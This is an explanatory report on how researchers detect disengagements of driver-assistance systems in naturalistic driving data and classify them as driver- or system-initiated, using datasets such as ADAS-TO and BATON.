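# Classifying driver-initiated and system-initiated disengagements of driver-assistance systems

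## What a disengagement is and why researchers classify it

Many current cars can steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. Either the driver or the system can end this assistance, which returns steering, speed control or both to the driver. This happens often in ordinary use. A disengagement is the change from active to inactive that the vehicle logs when the assistance ends. Researchers who record everyday driving collect thousands of these events and try to establish whether the driver or the system started each one, what prompted it and how close the car came to a conflict. The systems are common; in China, their penetration rate in passenger vehicles was 70.5 percent, according to ministry data released in July 2026 and reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

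A vehicle's log might record three disengagements on a thirty-mile drive over two motorways, with assistance active for twenty-four miles. First, the driver brakes for the exit to the second motorway, which switches the assistance off. On the second motorway, the lane lines disappear among roadworks cones, and the system chimes and switches itself off. After another eight assisted miles, a car cuts in close ahead. The driver steers round it, which ends the assistance again, and drives the rest of the way by hand.

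The count of three disengagements is correct but nearly useless on its own. The exit was part of the route, so assistance would have ended there however well the system worked. At the roadworks, the system reached a limit of its design. When the car cut in, the driver acted before the system did, so the count doesn't show whether the system would have braked in time. At least one of the three events was therefore not a fault. A count of zero would be no easier to interpret, because a driver who never steps in may have had an easy road or may have been looking at a phone.

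Real driving data contain a similarly awkward mixture of disengagements. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 disengagements from 364 drivers. They excluded those that led into a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a light or stop sign, along with scenes too unclear to judge. In the remaining 6,206 (38 percent), the driver continued along the lane or behind the same traffic.

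### What the system does and what the driver must do

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls speed and following distance, slowing the car behind slower traffic and speeding up again when the road clears. It does not steer. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. A system that controls both steering and speed, while the driver must supervise throughout, is called partial automation, or Level 2. ACC alone is Level 1. These levels come from the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually cited as J3016. UNECE (2024), the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, uses the name "driver control assistance systems" and also places them at Level 2.

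J3016 does not place ordinary cruise control above Level 0, because it does not respond to anything outside the car. The same is true of automatic emergency braking, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. An emergency-braking event is therefore not in itself a change in who is driving, though it may well happen within a second or two of one.

Under J3016, a Level 2 driver's duty to supervise includes monitoring the system, responding when it does something inappropriate, and performing whatever part of the driving it does not. SAE International gives the example of a driver who notices that ACC is not keeping its distance in a curve and brakes. By this definition, a takeover can be a normal part of the driver's role at Level 2.

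Every system also has an operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. Another of the standard's examples is an ACC designed for fully access-controlled freeways in fair weather. Drivers can easily take a Level 2 system out of its domain without any signal from the car. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) notes that a system intended only for highways may run anywhere with lane markings. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about simpler systems. An ACC reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so at a give-way line the driver has to recognise the situation and brake. This is one reason drivers start far more disengagements than systems do, and it means that logs often record a limit of the system as an action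 by the driver.

### Disengagement, takeover, override and takeover request

Four terms describe parts of the same handback, and researchers use them inconsistently. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) defines a disengagement as deactivation by the human operator or by the automation itself, and this report uses the term in the same sense. A disengagement is a time-stamped event in the vehicle's log.

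In a takeover, the driver resumes steering, speed control or both. This can happen before, after or at the same moment as the disengagement. A driver may brake or turn the wheel while the assistance is still active, and the system may switch off only once the input passes some threshold. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers began to act before the logged switch-off in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. By contrast, J3016 describes a steering feature that loses a camera and disengages at the same moment as it shows a malfunction message, so the driver takes over afterward. Wang and Zhou use "takeover" for every logged change from engaged to disengaged, which obscures the distinction between takeover and disengagement that their timing analysis depends on.

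An override is driver input that temporarily overrules the system without necessarily switching it off. Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, describe a driver who finds the car too slow in a bend, presses the accelerator, and lets the system resume after the curve. They call such a short takeover an "intervention", and also use the word for a change of set speed, where the driver never takes control. A study that counts interventions in this sense will find many more events per mile than one that counts logged disengagements, even with the same drivers on the same road.

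Whether a given action overrides the system or ends it depends on the car. Russell and colleagues listed what deactivated steering assistance in the five models they studied. Braking deactivated it in all five, and in the Tesla, so did turning the steering wheel. By that list, the driver who swerved round the car cutting in would have disengaged the system in the Tesla. In the Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes and Volvo, the same swerve without braking would have been an override, and the count of disengagements would have been two.

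A takeover request is a signal from the vehicle that the driver must resume control. The nearest term in J3016 is "request to intervene", which the 2021 edition uses only for Level 3, where the system does all of the driving within its domain and a person stays ready to step in. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Level 2 systems come with no such guarantee, because the driver is supposed to be supervising already. SAE International's 2026 edition of the taxonomy keeps this distinction in its short descriptions of the levels, in which the driver intervenes when needed at Level 2 and takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction at Level 3.

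Some Level 2 studies still use the term "takeover request". Russell and colleagues acknowledge the restriction on the term but argue against it because Level 2 drivers must also step in when the system cannot cope. Their argument is reasonable, but in four of their car models the alert meant only that the system had detected no hands on the wheel, and in the fifth only that the car had left its lane. They distinguished these alerts from "prompts", earlier reminders during which the steering assistance stayed on. Schwager and colleagues, by contrast, use the term mostly for cases where the vehicle detects that it is leaving its design domain. To compare the number of requests in two papers, a reader first needs to know which of these signals each paper counted.

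### The other meaning of disengagement

Other studies use "disengagement" to mean that the driver disengages from driving. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) defines driver disengagement as handling electronics or taking the hands off the wheel. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The longer they used Pilot Assist, Volvo's combination of ACC and lane centering, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel, compared with driving manually.

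"Disengagement" can also mean driver inattention, which can occur while the system is engaged. A driver who types a message while the car steers is disengaged in this sense, but the system stays on and the log contains no event. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a summary of proposed changes to the UN rules for these systems, lists "driver disengagement detection" near driver-state monitoring and visual engagement, where the term apparently refers to attention. From here on, "disengagement" means that the assistance switched off.

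### How a study records a drive

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving with cameras and sensors, without an experimenter in the car. Russell and colleagues leased ten cars, two of each model, and lent them to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Cameras filmed the road ahead and behind, the driver's face, the hands and lap, and the footwell. The equipment also logged GPS position and CAN data, the signals on the vehicle's internal network, such as speed, pedal use and, in many cars, whether the assistance is on. To supplement the network signals, the team filmed the instrument cluster and trained software to detect from the video whether the assistance was on.

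People behave differently at first with cameras in the car, but earlier research that Russell and colleagues cite suggests the effect wears off in less than an hour. Payment may matter more. The team paid participants partly by the mile and gave them a toll-road pass, which probably shifted some driving onto the fast roads where assistance works best, but it did not pay them to switch the assistance on.

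Wang and Zhou's records are narrower. Each is a twenty-second clip, covering the ten seconds before the disengagement and the ten after, with one video of the road ahead and vehicle signals at up to 100 readings a second. The clips include no view of the driver, so a researcher can see a car cut in and tell when the brake pedal was pressed, but not whether the driver had been watching the road.

### The four codes

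With the recording in hand, the researcher gives each event four codes. For the invented drive above they might look like this.

| Event | Initiator | Reason | Closeness to conflict | Engaged miles since assistance was last switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for the exit | Driver | Planned manoeuvre | None; no vehicle close ahead | 10 |
| Drop-out at roadworks | System | Lane lines missing | None | 6 |
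| Steering round the car cutting in | Driver | Another road user | Time-to-collision fell to 2 seconds | 8 |

A disengagement is driver-initiated if the driver starts it, for example by braking, steering or pressing cancel, without a prior request from the system. It is system-initiated if the system starts it, either by issuing a takeover request or by switching itself off. The code needs one rule for finding disengagements in the data and another for deciding whether the driver or the system acted first.

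The reason for a disengagement is harder to determine because the vehicle's network does not carry it. Schwager and colleagues sort reasons into leaving the design domain, correcting wrong map or sensor data, and personal preference. Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's assistance systems and identified thirty-five subcategories, including missing lane markings, passengers' discomfort and enjoyment of driving. How finely to divide the reasons depends on what the researcher wants to know and what the recorded data can show.

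Researchers often measure how close an event came to a conflict using time-to-collision (TTC), the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If the car that cut in was 12 metres away and the gap was shrinking by 6 metres a second, TTC was 2 seconds. TTC is defined only while the gap is closing, so it can't be calculated for the exit. Researchers also look for near-crashes, events without contact that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The swerve in the example was a near-crash if the driver had to steer sharply enough.

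Exposure is the distance over which the events could have happened. The three events occurred in 24 engaged miles, meaning miles with the assistance active, which gives one per 8 miles. Dividing by all 30 miles gives one per 10, and counting only the event that involved a conflict gives one per 24 engaged miles. The difference between total and engaged miles can be larger in real studies. Russell and colleagues' participants drove 216,585 miles, of which 70,384 were at 40 mph or more with both steering and speed control active. Dividing the same number of events by the smaller distance would give a rate about three times as high.

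### Who uses the results

Designers most want to know why disengagements happen. Schwager and colleagues propose using takeovers as feedback for tuning a system, especially when nothing had gone wrong and the driver just wanted a different speed. All seventeen of their participants agreed they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less.

Regulators need to know who or what initiated a disengagement and when. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, has a section on monitoring driver-assistance systems in operation. In China, a mandatory Level 2 standard takes effect in January 2027, and City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* quotes an industry official who expects crash data to show within seconds whether a human or the system was driving. That may be optimistic. In the one crash Russell and colleagues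 recorded with both functions active, the driver had tried to enter a buses-only entrance and pressed the brake before striking the gate at low speed. A status signal read at impact would presumably have shown manual driving, though the assistance had been on shortly before.

Safety researchers want to know whether assistance makes conflicts more or less likely, but crashes are so rare that studying them alone would take too long. Russell and colleagues found no statistical relationship between the use of assistance and the rate of crashes and near-crashes. They had only 71 such events, five of them minor crashes, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Researchers have turned to disengagements because they are far more common, even though most involve no danger.

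## Finding disengagements in the recorded data

Researchers find disengagements by searching the CAN data for moments when the assistance status changes from on to off. A program can do this quickly, but its raw list will include signal flickers, fumbled button presses, and cases where steering assistance stops while speed control keeps running. Researchers clean the list with rules about how long assistance must have been on and how long it must then stay off. The choice of rules can change the number of events severalfold.

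### The recordings in ADAS-TO

Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, takes its name from the usual abbreviation for advanced driver-assistance systems. It contains 16,446 clips from 2,585 drives and covers 99 vehicle models. Each car carried a comma device, a small computer with a camera that sits behind the windscreen and reads the vehicle's network. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that can steer and control speed. In some drives openpilot controlled the car, while in others it only logged data as the factory system drove. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips. The team made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and collected the rest from volunteers.

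*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the dataset, with 15,659 clips from 327 drivers, and gives several settings that the later paper leaves out. It lists 163 car models. The later version has fewer only because Wang and Zhou merged model years and powertrains, so that a hybrid and a plug-in RAV4 became one model.

### From status signals to a list of drops

For each reading, Wang, Xu and colleagues check two on-off signals, one for openpilot and one for the factory system. They treat assistance as on if either signal is on, so the same rule works for drives with either system.

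It isn't obvious which signals to read. The description of the *ADAS-TO* dataset on Hugging Face lists separate fields for whether openpilot is enabled and whether it is actively controlling the vehicle. These could differ during an override. If a car suspends speed control while the driver holds down the accelerator, an "active" field would drop, but an "enabled" field might not change. Because cars differ in how they treat the accelerator, Wang and Zhou left it out when they timed the driver's first action.

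With separate signals for steering and speed, the researcher can assign each reading to one of four states: manual, ACC only, steering assistance only (which some cars allow), or both functions together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of time drivers spent in each state in *BATON*, a second dataset from largely the same team. Drivers used both functions 38.5 percent of the time, steering alone 9.5 percent and ACC alone 6.8 percent, and drove manually for the remaining 45.2 percent. A downward transition is any step to a state with less assistance, including from both functions to ACC only.

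Neither dataset records that partial step as an event, because one signal is enough to keep the status on. Suppose the lane lines fade and the steering assistance switches off while ACC keeps running. The driver has to steer at once, but the either-signal rule doesn't count this as a disengagement. Wang, Li and colleagues justify grouping all the assisted states by arguing that any disengagement returns authority to the driver. That seems a good argument for counting partial drops as well.

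The two signals also don't always change together. In BATON, both went off at once in only 244 of 2,224 raw deactivations. Unless the researcher merges such steps, a single press of the brake could therefore appear in a state sequence as two steps a few readings apart, first from both functions to one and then from one to none.

### Gaps, minimum times and repeated switching

The raw list needs three kinds of cleaning, and their order affects the result. Bridging should come first. If the status goes off for a few tenths of a second and returns, the researcher treats the assistance as having stayed on. Wang, Xu and colleagues bridge gaps shorter than half a second, which is at most four or five readings in the 62 percent of their clips where signals arrive ten times a second.

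Wang, Xu and colleagues count a disengagement only if the assistance was on for at least one second and then off for at least one second. This rule could discard a real event if short gaps in the signal aren't bridged first. Suppose the signal drops out for 0.4 seconds, returns for 0.6 seconds, and then the driver brakes and drives on by hand. The dropout fails the rule because the assistance was off for too short a time, and the braking fails because the assistance had been on for only 0.6 seconds. If the researcher fills the gap first, the braking ends one long engaged stretch and is kept.

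The last step is to merge repeated switching. Several on-off changes within a few seconds can belong to one episode, for example when the driver presses the button twice or the car accepts a command and then rejects it. Wang, Li and colleagues require at least two seconds between events of the same kind. They also ignore any state that lasts less than a second, and keep only assisted stretches of two seconds or more and manual stretches of one second or more. These filters cut BATON's deactivations by 19 percent, from 2,224 to 1,793.

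Other researchers set much longer minimums. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, studied eight drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight drivers of Teslas with Autopilot, two Level 2 systems. They required ten seconds with the system on and then ten seconds of manual driving, which left 214 events from the Cadillacs and 525 from the Teslas. They wanted to describe how drivers handled the car in the ten seconds after a takeover, and switching the system back on sooner would have cut that period short. The rule suits their purpose, but it excludes every disengagement followed by a re-engagement within ten seconds, such as when a driver brakes for a car cutting in and presses the resume button five seconds later.

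| Source | Minimum time on | Minimum time off | Gaps | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues, ADAS-TO | 1 s | 1 s | Bridged if under 0.5 s | No rule given |
| *ADAS-TO* dataset card | 2 s | 2 s | Bridged if under 0.5 s | No rule given |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, BATON | 2 s | 1 s | A state must last 1 s | 2 s between events of the same kind |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 s | 10 s | No rule given | No rule given |

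The top two rows should agree but don't. Wang, Xu and colleagues started with 15,705 clips and dropped 46 that had system errors or invalid gear states. A mirrored copy of the dataset card gives the same number of clips but a different minimum time, two seconds each way. One of the two descriptions is presumably out of date. Wang and Zhou mention using minimum times, bridging and merging but give no values, so readers can't reproduce the 16,446 events from the paper alone.

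### One minute, three counts

An invented log shows how much the rules can affect which drops in assistance count as events. It covers sixty seconds of motorway driving, starting with steering and speed control both on. The table lists each moment when assistance drops, with a 1 under each rule set that counts it as an event. The "every step" column counts each downward transition in the state sequence, with no cleaning. The other two columns treat assistance as on while either function is on and bridge gaps under half a second. One then applies the one-second minimums and the other the ten-second minimums.

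| Second | What happens | How long the drop lasts | Every step | One-second minimums | Ten-second minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Both signals drop out and return | 0.4 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | Driver presses the accelerator; speed control pauses, steering stays on | 3 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | Lane lines fade; steering assistance stops, ACC stays on | 5 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | Driver brakes behind a slowing lorry; ACC switches off | 5 s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
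| 47 | Driver brakes for the exit; both functions switch off | 13 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **5** | **2** | **1** |

The same minute can be counted as having five, two or one disengagements, depending on the rule. Five is too high for most purposes because it includes a flicker and a press of the accelerator. The ten-second rule keeps only the planned exit, which is probably the least interesting event. It drops the braking at second 27 because the driver switched the assistance back on at second 32, so whether an event is counted can depend on what the driver did afterwards. If the driver had waited until second 37, the count would have been two.

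The drop at second 22 is the only one in which the system reached one of its own limits, and it appears only in the uncleaned list. A researcher studying lost steering assistance would do better to apply the one-second minimum to the state sequence itself and ignore steps that occur while the driver is pressing the accelerator. That gives three events, at seconds 22, 27 and 47.

The definition of "on" also changes the distance or time used to calculate disengagement rates. With the flicker bridged, at least one function was on for 42 seconds of this minute, but both were on for only 33.6 seconds.

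### Cutting the clip

After settling the list, Wang and Zhou cut twenty-second clips. Wang, Xu and colleagues chose this length so that the clips show the approach and the driver steadying the car, but are short enough to inspect and to train models on.

A fixed window can contain more than one change. In the invented log, a clip centred on second 27 would run from second 17 to second 37 and include both the loss of steering assistance before the braking and the re-engagement after it. Five of its last ten seconds would therefore not be manual driving. Wang and Zhou leave such later changes in the record. When they estimate how long a conflict takes to resolve, they stop following an event once the assistance comes back on. This keeps the quick re-engagements that Yang and colleagues lose, but shortens the follow-up for some events.

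Ten seconds may also be too short to show why the driver took over. Yang and colleagues searched the minute after each disengagement for a motorway exit. About four in ten of the gentlest takeovers led to an exit or a smaller road within that minute. The exit came on average 30 seconds after the disengagement in the Cadillacs and 22 seconds after it in the Teslas. Many of those exits would fall outside a ten-second clip, so a reviewer would see a car staying in its lane and could easily classify a planned exit as an unplanned takeover.

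The seconds just before the switch cause a different problem, because drivers often begin to brake or steer while the assistance is still on. Wang, Li and colleagues tested how much this affects attempts to predict takeovers. Their models used five seconds of data to predict whether a takeover would follow within three seconds. The team scored the models by average precision, on which a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about the share of positive cases. One model scored 0.478, against 0.120 for guessing. When the team removed the pedal and steering inputs and ended every window at least a second before the driver's first action, the same kind of model scored 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing. Most of the model's apparent predictive ability had come from data in which the driver was already taking over. A researcher who wants to describe the driving before a takeover should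 therefore end the window at the driver's first input, because the logged switch often comes later.

### Checking the clips on video

Wang and Zhou checked and sorted 16,446 clips. A program first flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops from steering, speed, road curvature and turn signals. Reviewers then watched the full twenty seconds of each clip alongside the signals. They did not accept a turn signal alone as proof of a lane change.

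| Label | Clips |
|---|---|
| Continued lane keeping or car following | 6,329 |
| Turn | 4,192 |
| Stop at a light, stop sign or similar control | 3,090 |
| Lane change, merge or diverge | 2,581 |
| Atypical or unclear | 254 |

The final analysis used 6,206 of the 6,329. The reviewers also excluded roundabouts, road humps and lane shifts in work zones. This makes car-following behaviour easier to study, but could remove events like the earlier example of the drop-out among roadworks cones, where the system fails and the driver had not planned to disengage it.

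A road-facing camera can confirm what the car was doing but not that the assistance was on, because the dashboard is out of view. If a status signal is wrong for some vehicle model, reviewers could watch every clip from that model without noticing. The instrument-cluster camera that Russell and colleagues used provides an independent check on the status, and it seems worth using on at least a sample of drives for a new vehicle model.

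### What ADAS-TO leaves out

The volunteers are unusual drivers, since most people do not fit an aftermarket device to their car. Wang, Xu and colleagues recruited them through online forums and user groups, and they are likely to know more than most drivers about what their systems can do. They may take over earlier than other drivers, or tolerate more before taking over. The dataset can't be used to tell which, because it has no comparison group of ordinary owners.

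The number of clips per driver also varies widely. In the earlier version, ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4 percent of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15. Car models are also unevenly represented. According to the dataset card, the Rivian R1, the Acura MDX and the Ford F-150 account for 5,216 clips, a third of the total. If one prolific driver always ends the assistance by tapping the brake, that habit can look like a general preference for braking. Wang and Zhou fit and test their models on different drivers and account for clustering by driver when estimating uncertainty. These steps guard against overconfidence but cannot make the sample representative.

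The recordings in the earlier version also run from December 2019 to February 2026, and openpilot changed more than once in that time how it controls speed. Clips from the start and end of that period may come from quite different systems, even in the same car.

The most serious limit for estimating a disengagement rate is that the clips don't cover continuous driving, so they omit the long stretches in which the assistance ran without incident. They total about 91 hours and contain one disengagement in every twenty seconds, but only because the team cut them that way. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that takeover probabilities would require continuous driving data. They evidently had some, since they drew comparison episodes without a takeover from the same drives. Publishing the engaged distance for each drive would remove much of the problem without releasing more video.

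### Recording both directions in BATON

BATON contains whole drives and records when drivers switch the assistance on as well as when it goes off. The full collection has 781 drives by 173 drivers, or 204.9 hours, with video of both the road and the cabin. Wang, Li and colleagues based their published results on a fixed subset of 565 drives (162.1 hours). None of the recordings come from ADAS-TO.

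Detecting both activations and deactivations lets the researcher measure how long each assisted stretch lasts and how long the driver waits before switching the system back on. It also helps check the detection rules, because a drive that starts and ends in manual mode must have equal numbers of activations and deactivations. BATON has 1,800 activations and 1,793 deactivations after cleaning. A few recordings that stopped with the assistance still on would explain the difference of seven, but a much larger gap would suggest that the rules were missing events.

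The continuous record also allows disengagements to be counted per hour of assisted driving. At least one assistance system was on for 88.8 hours of the subset, so the 1,793 cleaned events amount to about 20 per assisted hour, compared with about 25 for the 2,224 raw deactivations.

Five of the 150 drivers in the BATON subset account for 31 percent of the hours, and 80 drivers contributed less than half an hour each. BATON also covers a narrower range of systems than ADAS-TO. 96 percent of its transitions come from cars in which openpilot steered and the factory ACC controlled speed, so its rates mostly describe that combination.

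Per hour of all driving, with or without assistance, BATON has about 11 disengagements, while Yang and colleagues found about one for both the Cadillacs and the Teslas. The ten-second rule must account for some of this tenfold difference, but so must the roads, since more than nine in ten of Yang and colleagues' takeovers happened on freeways or other highways. The two effects can't be separated using the published totals alone. Applying the ten-second minimums to BATON's continuous logs and counting the remaining disengagements could measure the rule's effect directly.

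## Deciding whether the driver or the system ended assistance

A cleaned list of disengagements shows when assistance went off, but not whether the driver or the system ended it. Researchers sometimes add that label without testing it. Yang and colleagues selected 739 events using the on/off status of the assistance. They describe no check for alerts or driver input, although their introduction is about driver-initiated takeovers. Schwager and colleagues later describe the same 739 events as driver-initiated. That is probably right for most of them, since drivers start far more disengagements than systems do. But any system-initiated disengagements in the set are mislabeled, and a reader can't tell how many there are.

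### Four questions for each event

An annotator can settle most events by answering four questions and recording the answers along with the label.

1. Which function ended? If steering assistance and speed control went off at different times, code each one separately.
2. Did the system issue an alert in the ten seconds before the switch-off? Note whether it told the driver to take over or only reminded the driver to hold the wheel or watch the road.
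3. Did the driver brake, steer, accelerate or press cancel? Note whether that input ends assistance in this car model or only overrides it.
4. Was the input under way when assistance went off? Wang and Zhou note which controls were active between 0.3 seconds before the logged switch-off and 0.1 seconds after it, and this window is a sensible default.

The answers lead to one of three labels.

| What the record shows | Label |
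|---|---|
| A takeover request, followed by driver input or a switch-off | System-initiated |
| No request; an input that ends assistance in this model was under way at the switch-off | Driver-initiated |
| The same, but the system visibly reached a limit at that moment | Undetermined |
| No request and no such input; the button signals show that nobody pressed cancel | System-initiated |
| No request and no such input; the car's button signals are missing | Undetermined |

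Whether annotators code each function separately can change who appears to have ended assistance. For example, the lane lines may fade and steering assistance may stop a few seconds before the driver brakes, which ends ACC. An annotator who codes each function separately records a system-initiated end of steering assistance and a driver-initiated end of ACC. If the event list treats assistance as on while either function is on, the annotator labels only the braking, and the entire return to manual driving looks like the driver's decision.

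Alerts are often the hardest evidence to find. ADAS-TO includes alert states from the control software, which presumably cover openpilot's own alerts but not every chime from a factory system. A camera pointed at the instrument cluster, like the one Russell and colleagues used, would show most visual alerts. Without one, an alert may be missing from the data only because the equipment could not record it.

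The inputs that end assistance differ between cars. To prepare for the third question, the team should list these inputs for each model and software version in the study before coding begins.

### Why the order of the timestamps is not enough

One way to classify a disengagement is to attribute it to whichever acted first, the driver or the system, but the two times can be very close. Wang and Zhou calculate a lead time, the time of the logged disengagement minus the time of the driver's first braking or steering input. A positive lead means that the driver acted while assistance was still on. Leads were positive in 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

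A lead that short is within the error of many recordings. Many ADAS-TO clips have readings only every 0.1 seconds. Suppose a driver touches the brake at 5.03 seconds and the assistance goes off at 5.08. Both changes first appear in the reading at 5.1 seconds, so the calculated lead is zero. Wang and Zhou group zero leads with negative ones, so they would count this event in the 34.4 percent in which the driver's action came "at or after" the switch-off.

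Delay can also reverse the recorded order of events, because the pedal signal and the assistance status may come from different control units, and one message can reach the recorder later than the other. For example, the system might switch itself off at 5.00 seconds, and the driver, already reacting to the hazard, might touch the brake at 5.05. If the status message arrives 0.15 seconds late, the log shows braking at 5.05 and the switch-off at 5.15, so the driver appears to have acted first.

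Half of the takeovers had a lead of 0.08 seconds or less, so if the status signal consistently lagged the pedal and steering signals by 0.08 seconds, the driver would actually have acted first in about 50 percent of takeovers instead of 65.6 percent. The share would be lower still if the median covers only the positive leads. Wang and Zhou do not report such a lag, but they warn that small differences between the two times depend on signal timing and processing.

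The lead time also depends on the car, because each maker decides how far the driver must press the pedal or how hard the driver must turn the wheel before assistance ends. One car might switch off as soon as the brake pedal moves, giving a lead of a few hundredths of a second. Another might resist a gentle turn of the wheel for half a second before switching off. Wang and Zhou's figure pools 99 models, so it partly reflects how manufacturers designed their switch-off rules.

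Wang and Zhou count steering only when the car detects the driver's hand on the wheel and the wheel is turning faster than 2 degrees per second, so a driver who holds the wheel firmly while the system tries to turn it may not be counted as steering. They measure the lead for each input from the start of its unbroken stretch of activity. If a driver helps the car round a long bend for four seconds and then cancels, the lead is four seconds, even though the driver may have decided to end assistance much later than that stretch began.

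Timing can still rule out some explanations. A driver can't notice a switch-off and move a foot to the brake within a tenth of a second, so a driver who starts braking that soon after assistance ends was already acting before it ended. Braking that starts two seconds after the switch-off could be a response to it, but the driver could also have ended assistance with the cancel button and then braked. Wang and Zhou conclude that the timing of inputs does not identify the cause of every exit.

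### Why the accelerator needs different treatment

Wang and Zhou leave the accelerator out of the lead time because pressing it only pauses speed control in some cars but ends assistance in others. Suppose a driver accelerates past a lorry for four seconds, releases the pedal, and brakes for a queue a second later. If pressing the accelerator counted as the first action, the lead time would be about five seconds in a car that only pauses speed control. It would be near zero in a car that ends assistance, and the braking would come after the logged event. The difference would be due to the cars' pedal rules rather than how early the drivers intervened.

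The drawback is that a takeover in which the driver only accelerates has no lead time. An annotator deciding who ended assistance should still record accelerator input, since in some models pressing the accelerator ends assistance. Wang and Zhou also record it, to describe how the driver responded.

### How small an input can end assistance

*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), by four members of Yang and colleagues' team, examines what ends Autopilot. It uses vehicle signals matched with GPS and video from 98 trips, about 97 hours, by two drivers over three years. Statistical models related the driving signals to whether Autopilot disengaged. Even small steering wheel rotations and speed changes were associated with disengagement, and the paper concludes that they cause it.

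That conclusion is easier to accept for steering than for speed. Tesla's steering assistance ends when the driver turns the wheel, so a small rotation can directly cause the disengagement. A change of speed could be a cause of the disengagement if the driver touched the brake, or a result of it, because a car slows down after its speed control switches off unless the driver presses the accelerator.

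Two drivers are too few to show how people in general use Autopilot. Their data are more useful as evidence about the car, because its software sets how much steering ends assistance, although updates may have changed that amount over three years. A steering threshold suitable for finding swerves may miss the input that ended assistance in a Tesla. The event would then appear to have no driver input, and an annotator could mistake it for a system exit.

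### Cases in which the two rules disagree

Researchers can classify a disengagement by who acted first or by whether the driver or the system caused it. Under the first rule, an act counts only if it could end assistance, which includes a takeover request, a switch-off by the system, or a driver input that ends assistance in that vehicle model. Under the second, researchers attribute the disengagement to the system if a system limit or fault made it necessary, and to the driver if the driver's state, choice or mistake did. The rules agree on ordinary events, such as braking for an exit, but disagree on some harder ones.

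| Case | Who acted first | Whose condition caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering assistance fails silently while the driver is already steering | Driver if steering ends assistance in that car; system if it only overrides | System |
| Driver presses cancel, which leaves no pedal or steering trace | Driver if a button signal or cabin video shows the press; otherwise undetermined | Driver, unless the driver was correcting a system error |
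| Driver nudges the wheel by accident and assistance ends | Driver | Driver |
| System switches off after the driver ignores attention warnings | System | Driver |
| Driver accelerates beyond the system's braking authority, and the system asks the driver to take over | System | Driver |
| Driver brakes on hearing an alert that the system has reached its limit | System | System |

A silent failure is hard to recognise because the driver's steering hides it. In a Tesla, the log would look the same as for an ordinary takeover by steering, so the first rule labels it "driver" by default. The annotator can look for signs that the system reached a limit at the same moment, such as lane lines disappearing on the video. ADAS-TO also records the software's confidence in the lane lines and the steering torque it commanded. If the torque fell to zero while the driver's hand pressure stayed constant,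 the system probably stopped steering first. If the evidence conflicts, "undetermined" is the better label.

Both rules classify an accidental nudge of the wheel as driver-initiated, even though the driver never meant to take over. A note that the act looked unintended is useful, because a designer may want to raise the steering threshold. The driver may also remember the event differently. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) has a category for "random disengagements", in which the Tesla users interviewed did not know why the system had switched off. The paper classes these as system-initiated, but some could well have been caused by small movements of the wheel that the driver did not notice. Yang and colleagues, citing the same interviews, mention random disengagements in a passage about driver-initiated ones.

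When a system switches off because the driver ignored its warnings, the two rules give opposite answers. Nordhoff and De Winter also label these events system-initiated, following the first rule. They have a separate category for false positives, in which the system disengaged even though the driver was supervising. Both kinds of event are system-initiated under the first rule, but under the second, a real lapse of attention would count as driver-initiated and a false positive as system-initiated. An annotator applying the second rule needs a view of the driver's face to tell them apart.

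Braking authority is the hardest braking that the system can apply. Suppose an ACC can slow the car by at most 3 metres per second squared, and the car is 20 metres behind a lorry. Wang and Zhou calculate the braking needed to avoid a collision as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the car needs 1.6 metres per second squared, which the system can apply. If the driver presses the accelerator until the closing speed is 12, the car needs 3.6, and the system has to issue a takeover request. The driver acted first, but in a car where the accelerator only overrides assistance, the system's request was the first act that could end it. The annotator can also see from the calculation that the driver created the problem.

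If a driver brakes on hearing an alert, the braking comes before the system switches off, so an annotator who has only the pedal and status signals will label the event driver-initiated. An annotator who finds the alert should change the label to system-initiated and record how long after the alert the driver braked. If the delay was only a tenth of a second, the driver had almost certainly decided to brake before hearing the alert. The event is still labeled system-initiated, but a study of how drivers respond to takeover requests should exclude it. If the alert was only a reminder to hold the wheel, it was not a takeover request, and the event is driver-initiated.

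The first rule is the better choice for the initiator code because it depends mostly on things that vehicles and cameras can record, and researchers can put the cause in the separate reason code. When the system switches off because the driver is inattentive, the initiator is "system" and the reason is "driver inattention". If the initiator code were based on the cause, this event would not count as a system exit, even though the driver had to take over at a moment they did not choose. The first rule's drawback is that a driver who steps in just before the system fails is coded as "driver", so anyone judging how capable a system is also needs the reason code.

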